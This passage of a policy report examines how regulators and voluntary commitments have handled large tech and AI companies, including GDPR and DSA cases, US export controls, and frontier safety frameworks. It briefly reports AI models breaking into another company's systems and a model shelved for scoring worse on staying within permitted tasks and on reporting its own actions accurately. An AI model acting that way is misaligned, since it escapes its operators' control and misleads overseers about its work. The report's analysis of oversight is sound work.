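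The three cases from 2021 took between 19 and 43 months, while the technology cases numbered from 2018 took between 32 and 74. This may not mean enforcement got faster, because the list leaves out unfinished inquiries and the slowest cases from 2021 may still be open. Other European regulators also had to push the regulator, voting to overrule it and demand tougher penalties in two-thirds of the decisions counted in ICCL's *EU Big Tech enforcement reaches crisis point ahead of 5-year anniversary* (2023).

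The Google fine came more than six and a half years after the end of the period it covered. According to the Data Protection Commission (2026), the case concerned what Google did with location data between May 2018 and February 2020.

Enforcement is slow outside Ireland too. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €825 million in a case that grew out of a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to MLex's *Uber’s €825m GDPR fine follows cooperation between Dutch, French privacy watchdogs* (2026). Ireland's backlog is also growing. Its regulator received 16,160 new cases in 2025 and concluded 11,734, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026).

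### Why companies have paid so little

By April 2026 the Irish regulator had imposed €4.04 billion in fines and collected about €20 million, of which €17 million came from a single fine on Meta. Under Irish law, nobody has to pay until a court confirms the fine, and an appeal stops the regulator from collecting. Of the fines imposed by April, companies had appealed against every one above €17 million. Google challenged its fine within seven weeks, according to The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026).

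Ordinary organisations such as councils, hospitals and banks mostly pay their fines, and Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn owe nearly all of the unpaid money. RTÉ (2026) made non-payment look more widespread by reporting that less than 10% of the 2020 fines had been paid. The regulator lists all six of those fines as collected. RTÉ's figures match the money received in each calendar year, regardless of when the regulator imposed the fines.

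Appeals can take as long as the investigations. LinkedIn was fined €310 million in October 2024, and two years later the courts were still dealing with preliminary issues in its challenge (The Irish Times, *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge*, 2026). WhatsApp's appeal against its 2021 fine was still pending in April 2026.

TikTok's appeal moved faster. In June 2026, about 13 months after the decision on its data transfers to China, the High Court agreed with the regulator on the law and upheld the €530 million fine. But the court also told the regulator to reconsider its order to stop the transfers, which TikTok can continue in the meantime (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*).

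A fine deters much less than its size suggests when payment is uncertain and many years away. Ireland may still collect billions in unpaid fines eventually, and a company may change its practices to avoid the next case.

### The Digital Services Act

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), published in October 2022, enforcement against the largest companies does not depend on Ireland. The Commission supervises platforms and search engines that reach about a tenth of the EU's population each month, and national regulators supervise the rest. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026).

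Governments were late in setting up the national part of enforcement. Each had to appoint a coordinator with full powers by 17 February 2024. The Commission sent its first formal letters 67 days after that deadline, to six states (European Commission, *Commission calls on Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Poland, Portugal and Slovakia*, 2024). In May 2025 it took Czechia, Cyprus, Poland, Portugal and Spain to the EU's highest court (Euronews, 2025). Poland had no properly appointed coordinator, the other four had coordinators without the necessary powers, and none of the five had set penalties, according to *EU refers Czechia, Spain, Cyprus, Poland, Portugal to court*.

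Almost fifteen months had passed since the deadline, so the threat of legal action had not worked quickly. The Commission has been even slower with the AI Act. Sixteen months after the Act's deadline, it had apparently sent no formal letters.

The Commission itself began work sooner, sending X a request for information in October 2023, just under a year after the DSA's publication. It opened formal proceedings on 18 December 2023 and fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, the first fine under the DSA (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). The fine came 718 days after the proceedings opened and a little over three years after the DSA's publication.

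The European Commission fined X over the blue tick it sells to users, its poor advertising archive and its obstruction of researchers who wanted data. These were probably the easiest breaches to prove. The Commission left its suspicions about illegal content and disinformation for later. The fine was lower than expected and did not take into account the revenues of Elon Musk's other businesses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025).

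X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X, and the Commission replied that it was ready to defend its decision, according to Cook and Chan (2026) in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. Users may still see changes before the court decides, because in July the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the rules, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

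The Commission opened a second case against X on 26 January 2026 over sexual images made with Grok. It was still undecided on 3 December, 311 days later. If it takes as long as the first case, a decision will come in January 2028.

One part of this case may be fairly simple. Very large platforms have to assess the risks of their services every year. According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, none of X's three reports so far mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". The Commission could establish that an assessment was missing without counting the illegal images Grok had produced. X might argue that Grok is a separate service, but Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between the two and concludes that Grok is either part of X or closely enough related that X had to assess it.

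Companies can also delay a case before a regulator has reached any findings. When Ireland's media regulator began investigating X under the DSA, X and Musk went to court and got the investigation paused. The High Court later rejected their challenge and let it continue, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court*.

### Ten days in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante's president signed the order alone, under an urgency procedure, before hearing from the company. The Garante thought OpenAI had no apparent legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models. It also objected to the lack of proper privacy information and age checks.

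OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. In April the Garante published conditions for its return, and the service came back on the 28th with clearer privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a question about the user's age.

The Garante was using the same GDPR that had produced so little in Ireland. It could move faster partly because OpenAI had no EU headquarters at the time, so there was no lead regulator to wait for. A temporary order also required much less evidence than a final decision. The Garante was also slow to reach a final decision, announcing a €15 million fine in December 2024, 631 days after the order. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

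OpenAI has since set up its European headquarters in Dublin, which makes the Irish regulator the lead authority. Italy could still take urgent measures, but the GDPR normally limits them to three months.

The Garante has stopped other AI services in the same way. It acted against Replika, a companion chatbot, in February 2023, and more than two years later fined its developer €5 million. In January 2025 it restricted DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, ten days after the company released its R1 model and two days after asking for information. In October 2025 it acted against Clothoff, an app for making fake nude pictures.

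These orders, like Ofcom's fines, work best on companies that want to stay in the country. OpenAI negotiated, while DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it.

### Export controls and subpoenas in the United States

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. From then on, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models or give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to them.

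Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It presumably had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 the next day, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

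No AI law required the department to act, and it did not have to set up a new office, but it did stretch its existing powers. Export controls usually restrict the transfer of sensitive technology, but this order restricted the mere use of a model, which Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes as unprecedented.

The FTC also relied on an old power, its authority over unfair and deceptive business practices. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands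 (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

The FTC has not published the dates of the subpoenas, so it is hard to say how quickly it acted. If the hacking incidents disclosed in July prompted the investigation, the FTC took at most about fifteen weeks to act. The EU's AI Office, a new body, sent its first requests for information in August, so the older FTC had no obvious advantage at this early stage.

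### What the quick cases have in common

| Authority and target | Possible trigger | Days to first action | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garante, ChatGPT | Data leak | 10 | Service blocked for four weeks |
| Garante, DeepSeek | Release of R1 | 10 | Order issued, jurisdiction disputed |
| Commerce Department, Anthropic | Not public | 10 from an executive order on AI | Models offline for 19 days |
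| FTC, Anthropic and OpenAI | Perhaps the July incidents | Not public | Companies had to supply information |
| Ofcom, X | Grok images | 7 from first contact | Companies had to supply information |

In each case an established agency used a power it already had. Most of the cases also followed a publicly visible event, and somebody senior wanted to act. Having an established agency with existing powers is not enough. New York's consumer department met both conditions when it took on the city's law on hiring tools, as did the Irish regulator in 2018.

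The kind of action matters more. Regulators almost everywhere, including Ofcom and the Commission, can open an investigation quickly. The Garante and the Commerce Department were unusual because their first step stopped a product, and they could take that step on a suspicion. The Commission can also order interim measures under the DSA in urgent cases, but it had apparently not done so over Grok, so the slow pace of that case is partly the Commission's choice.

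This comparison has a serious weakness because it relies on cases that are famous for being fast and involving well-known companies. Nobody has counted the times an agency had the power to act, saw a visible problem and did nothing, and those cases might have just as much in common with each other. The examples show that an authority can act within days under an old law, but not how often this happens or whether any of the shared conditions caused the speed.

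Quick enforcement also isn't necessarily right. The Garante's block in Italy led to better privacy notices, but users lost a useful tool for four weeks, and the Garante never had to show that the block prevented any particular harm.

### What companies and the public lose

OpenAI had no chance to respond before the Garante issued its order, but it could read the reasons, reply within 20 days and go to court. The public could read the reasons too, and every other chatbot company could see from the April conditions what the Garante expected.

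The Commerce Department disclosed much less. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish its order, and Anthropic said only that the government cited "national security authorities". According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), it was unclear which changes or assurances persuaded the department to withdraw the restrictions. American export-control law also exempts such decisions from the usual public consultation and most court review, so a company that disagrees has few ways to challenge them.

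There is a case for acting this way. If a model can help someone do serious damage, a month's notice gives them a month to use it, and an explanation might tell them how. A temporary ban is also easy to reverse. But outsiders cannot tell whether the model the department kept offline for nineteen days was dangerous. Other developers did not learn what to avoid, and a government could use the same power to punish a company it dislikes.

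A slow procedure doesn't guarantee a sound decision either. The Irish regulator spent 43 months on TikTok's data transfers to China and still has to reconsider the most important part of its order.

The Italian procedure is the better model for emergencies because it skips the prior hearing but keeps the published reasons and the right to go to court. Once the models were offline, the Commerce Department could have published a summary of its concerns without the sensitive technical details. That would probably have taken a few days.

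## Have voluntary frontier-AI commitments been kept?

Companies have at least partly kept many of their voluntary commitments on frontier AI, but often late, and they have rewritten some of the most demanding ones. Such commitments can take effect faster than the laws described so far, because nobody has to write a code of practice or hire inspectors first. But few included any means of checking whether companies kept them.

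### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to:

- test models for dangers before release, partly with outside testers
- share information about risks with governments and each other
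- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who steals them run it
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated sound and images
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- research the risks to society
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer

The text of the commitments included no deadline. The White House said the companies were starting immediately, and the commitments were to last until regulations covered the same issues.

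The commitments covered only some models. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version only to models more powerful than the company's own best model. A smaller or cheaper model could therefore be exempt from all the promises.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using material each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

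The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The study gives the average for this area as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure is possible. Each company could earn three points, for a total of 48. No company earned all three, so the five that scored above zero could have earned at most two points each, or 21% of the total.

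Companies also scored poorly on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, averaging 34%. This is harder to excuse, because a company that pays for such reports has good reason to say so publicly. Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated material, averaging 92%, but those that make no audio or images got the points automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%.

### What a score of 53% means

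The 53% figure reflects what the companies disclosed, so the share of promises they kept may be different. Only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish what they were doing. A company that protects its model weights well but doesn't disclose this gets a zero, the same score as one that leaves them on an unprotected server. About half of the study's 480 answers are zeros, and outsiders cannot tell which reflect broken commitments and which reflect undisclosed compliance. Some secrecy about security is sensible, since a detailed description of the protections would help someone steal the weights. But at least one company publicly met each of the three requirements on weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

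Some scores may be too generous because the researchers gave credit for a published step even if the company also did something that worked against it. For example, Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation.

The scores also can't show whether the promises changed what the companies did. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which helps sell the models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The six include the best-known developers, which might have done much of this work without making the promises. Some of the other ten hardly develop models, so a promise to guard model weights means little for them.

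A missing safety report is easier to spot than weak security. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its safety report about three weeks later. It had told TechCrunch that the first version was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report because it did not consider the model a frontier model. That position is consistent with the narrow scope of the 2023 text. The narrow scope is a weakness because many people can use a model that is not its developer's most powerful.

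### Access for government testers

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, a group of governments and leading AI companies agreed that governments should help test new models before release. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to run these tests.

Wang and colleagues found evidence that only two of the 16 companies they studied, OpenAI and Anthropic, had shared non-public information with the US government by the end of 2024. Both had agreements that let the American institute examine their models directly. The British and American institutes also jointly tested a new model from each company before its release in late 2024. The Bletchley promise therefore led to real tests, but only of a few companies' models.

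The next summit, in Seoul, did little to widen access. Under its text, companies are to consider the results of outside evaluations, including those by their home governments, "as appropriate". A company can still claim to follow that wording while giving a government no access. In 2026, before its legal powers began, the EU's AI Office was still having trouble getting access to some advanced models.

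### The frameworks promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it will handle severe risks. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policies, lists what a framework should contain. The company must define thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and explain how it will stay below them. If it can't stay below them, it must not develop or deploy the model.

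The frameworks were due by the next summit, which began in Paris on 10 February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, used that date for its tracker. On 19 February it reported that most of the 16 companies, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had fallen short on at least one part of the promise.

Four more companies had signed by the end of 2025. The table combines the signatories with the published frameworks listed in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that studies the dangerous abilities of AI models.

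| Position in December 2025 | First 16 signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Something narrower published | IBM, Samsung | |
| No framework published | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Minimax |

Ten months after the deadline, ten of the first 16 had published a framework. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices.

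xAI published a draft for the Paris summit and set itself a deadline for the final version, which it missed, according to Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*. A new version followed in August 2025.

Still, the twelve frameworks are a real change. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), companies began publishing such documents only in September 2023. Anthropic published its first one eight months before the Seoul summit, so the summit did not prompt it, but Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and several others had nothing comparable when they signed. Lawmakers have since used these documents as a starting point for binding rules, including in the EU's code of practice.

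### How much the frameworks promise

A company can publish a framework on time and still commit to very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 weighted criteria. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

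Most companies scored close to zero on plans for finding risks nobody has thought of yet. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. For the risk of losing control of a model, companies typically described research they hoped to do instead of protections they would apply. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

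The wording often leaves the company free to do as it likes. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final say. A commitment that the company may consider a pause is hard to break.

Unlike the White House study, Stelling and colleagues' assessment covered what companies had written down, and a company's practice may be better or worse than its document. Their standard is demanding and comes from an earlier paper led by one of them. A new industry will naturally score poorly against nuclear power. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so most companies could have promised much more without inventing anything.

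### Companies can also change the promise

*Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how developers edit their frameworks, distinguishes between changes that a company announces and changes that it makes without comment. It gives these examples of weakening:

| Company | Change | Announced? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Removed its promise to pause even if others did not | Yes, with a long explanation |
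| OpenAI | Allowed itself to adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | Yes |
| OpenAI | Ordinarily exempted adapted versions of a lower-risk model from additional safety measures | No, only in a footnote |
| xAI | Replaced its promise to have outsiders test its safeguards | No |

The Seoul commitments allow a company to change its approach if it is open about the change and gives reasons. OpenAI's footnote and xAI's unexplained edit are hard to reconcile with that condition. Anthropic's change was much larger but probably met it, because even a company's most important promise, not to develop a model that is too dangerous, is one of the approaches it may change or give up if it explains why.

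Anthropic's original policy committed it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The promise also covered deployment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. The company had apparently never announced a pause under the policy, so the public never found out whether it would have kept the promise.

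Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Anthropic (2026) also presented the new version of its policy as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The policy now provides for regular, externally reviewed risk reports. It also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

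The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises from AI companies worthless.

Anthropic's argument has some force. If one careful company stops while its rivals carry on, less careful developers may produce the same dangerous models. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and a promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing is expensive. The external reviews may be more useful than the old promise because outsiders will learn about the risks before an emergency, but they don't oblige the company to stop.

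Anthropic then issued three more versions by 26 May, according to its list of current and past policies. Outsiders can't easily hold a company to a policy that goes through four versions in 91 days, even if every change improves it.

OpenAI's clause about rivals creates a different problem. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies measure their own risks against their competitors', standards could fall across the industry, because one company's careless release would allow the others to relax theirs.

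### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had been expected to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether a model stays within the tasks it has permission to do, and the other tested whether it accurately reports what it did (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

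OpenAI tested a model, got a bad result and gave up a release it presumably wanted. That is better evidence of taking safety testing seriously than any published framework, because a company that treated testing as pure publicity would have kept quiet and released the model.

But OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. Two months earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported the day after OpenAI shelved Astra that its executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before those incidents. It is unclear whether any written commitment required the company to hold Astra back. If managers made that choice themselves, future managers could choose differently. The public usually learns that a company has withheld a model only if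 the company or a journalist reveals it, so nobody knows how often developers release models after similar results.

### The government's own record

American agencies have also been slow to follow AI mandates, even legally binding ones. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, examined how the federal government had implemented two executive orders and one Act on AI. They could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 legal requirements. Nearly half of the agencies, including some that clearly used AI, had not published the required inventory of their AI uses.

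This study also relied on public information, so agencies may have done some of the missing work without publishing it. That caveat doesn't apply to the inventories, which agencies were required to publish.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating another voluntary arrangement. Developers can give national security agencies access to their most cyber-capable models up to 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the arrangement gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, though ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to get two Anthropic models taken offline.

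The details are in a framework that the administration has kept confidential. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

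There may be good reasons to keep the test results secret, especially if they describe ways to attack computer systems. There seems to be less reason to keep the rules of the arrangement secret. Outsiders could read the promises of 2023 and 2024, vague as they were, but without seeing these rules they can't tell what the companies have agreed to or whether they are doing it.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

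On 29 September 2026, Trump signed another set of voluntary commitments with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. The White House's later statements list Musk's SpaceX in place of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the draft (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

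Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the companies agreed to:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They should also keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
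3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

On paper, this would be an improvement for several of the companies. The second layer resembles the internal audit that most of the frameworks lacked in 2025, and the third would involve someone from outside the company.

The Accord creates no legal duties, though its text leaves open turning the measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, welcomed it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

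It originally had no dates either. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and told developers to report incidents, as Stan (2026) describes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It met the six companies on 3 December, 65 days after the signing, and they agreed on these deadlines:

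| What each company agreed to do | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce the technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt basic in-house standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to get independent board members to meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

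The last item is weaker than the others because the companies only "will aim" to hold that meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive the first report two years later and still have met the deadline for hiring one.

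Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that sign them and let the public verify the results. The Accord is more precise than the 2023 promises, because whether a company has an auditor on 31 December is a yes-or-no question. It does less well on suitability, since Nvidia, primarily a chip maker, signed the same text as OpenAI. Its biggest weakness is verification, because under the terms reported so far, the auditors report to the company's board and neither the company nor the government has to publish the findings.

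By early December the companies had agreed to the dates, but none of the deadlines had passed. The White House had apparently not announced that any of the six had appointed its auditor under the Accord. The companies had four weeks from the meeting to do so, which is little time to find a firm that understands frontier models and has no financial ties to the company. The quickest way to meet the deadline may be to give an evaluator the company already works with the title of auditor. It would help if each company published the auditor's name, what the auditor may examine and who is paying.

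## What stands behind the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois?

Since September 2025, three American states have passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, like those promised in Seoul, and to follow it. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that fails to do so for up to $1 million for a first violation. None of the three laws lets officials test a model or block its release on safety grounds. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and by early December the attorney general had apparently announced no case under it. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

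### How the laws differ

The main duties fall on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller companies that train such models must also report serious incidents, but only large developers can be fined for failing to do so.

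The table is based on the texts of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, final version March 2026 | July 2026 |
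| Duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits a year later |
| What a large developer must do | Publish and follow a framework, report on each new model, send the state summaries of risks from internal use | The same, and register | The same, register, and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Incident reports due | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
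| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Who can seek penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new office for registration | Attorney general; the agency for registration |
| Staff and money | Existing agencies, no charge to developers | New office, paid for by developers | Existing agency, paid for by developers |
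| What could start a case | Incident reports, whistleblowers, public tips | Incident reports, public tips, missing registration | Incident reports, whistleblowers, public tips, missing registration, audits |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, so they can't easily delay the report by continuing to investigate. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

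Registration means filing a statement with the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. New York had opened registration by November 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The state's new office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, which makes this duty much easier to enforce than the others because anyone can check whether a company is on the list. After a hearing, the office can fine a company that has not filed $1,000 a day without going to court. Illinois has nearly the same system, but California has no register.

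New York's office can also make rules, including new reporting requirements, so it may be able to fill some gaps in the law without new legislation. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, treats this power as one of the Act's main features.

None of the three states appears to have published how many people work on its law. California's Office of Emergency Services now employs at least one person who knows the subject, Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. Two other contributors to the report have joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

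The officials who receive the reports are not always the ones who can sue. California's emergency office may pass an incident report to other state agencies but doesn't have to. New York's office must consider sending reports to the attorney general. In Illinois, the attorney general gets the reports directly.

### What the Illinois auditors will check

The annual audit has "no analog in California or New York law", according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, without redactions, though the developer may require the auditor to read it on site and take no notes.

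The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material failures and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. This is a clear improvement on the White House Accord, which doesn't require anyone to publish anything.

But the audit has gaps. The state receives only the redacted copy. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its framework, not whether the framework is strict enough to prevent a disaster. Incident reporting is in a different section of the Act, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported every incident. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first results may not appear until 2029.

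### What the bills lost before they became law

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It contained mandatory audits, a regulatory board and bans on deploying some models, according to Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026). SB 53 was a milder replacement, and legislators removed several of its enforcement provisions as well:

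- Independent audits were still in the bill in summer 2025, in the list of sections given by Stanford Law School (2025). The signed law requires none.
- The same list includes publishing assessments of the risks from internal use. Developers now send summaries of these to the state in confidence.
- In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a bill under which the attorney general received incident reports and could update the definition of a large developer. By September the reports went to the emergency office, and the Department of Technology could only advise the Legislature on definitions.
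- Late amendments narrowed the protection for whistleblowers, according to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. It now covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Others have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the weakening followed lobbying by the technology industry. The loss of the attorney general's power over definitions may matter most in the long run. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing, the 10²⁶ threshold will not cover those models until the Legislature passes a new law.

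Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments lowered the penalties and replaced a threshold based on computing spending with one based on revenue (Loring, 2026, *New York's RAISE Act*). They also delayed the law's start by more than nine months, from 90 days after enactment to January 2027.

In return, New York got the new office and a way to pay for it. The amended Act's definition of a catastrophe is also wider and covers more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, whereas the earlier version required at least 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This was probably a good bargain, since New York City's hiring law shows that fines achieve little without staff who look for violations.

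Illinois legislators adopted the audits that California had dropped, but gave developers until 2028 to prepare for them.

### The first alleged breach of SB 53

According to SB 53's text, the major developers had already published frameworks before the law, so the existence of these documents is little evidence of its effect. Since January 2026, a large developer can be fined for not following its framework. It can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and explained why at length, which looks compatible with this rule.

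The Midas Project made the first known allegation of a breach that same month, over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that these safeguards were needed only if a model also had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had explained what it meant in the model's safety report.

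The dispute shows a weakness of letting companies write the rules that bind them. If a framework is vague, the company can answer a complaint with its own reading of it. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. New York's Act may help a little because it requires developers to describe their practices "in detail".

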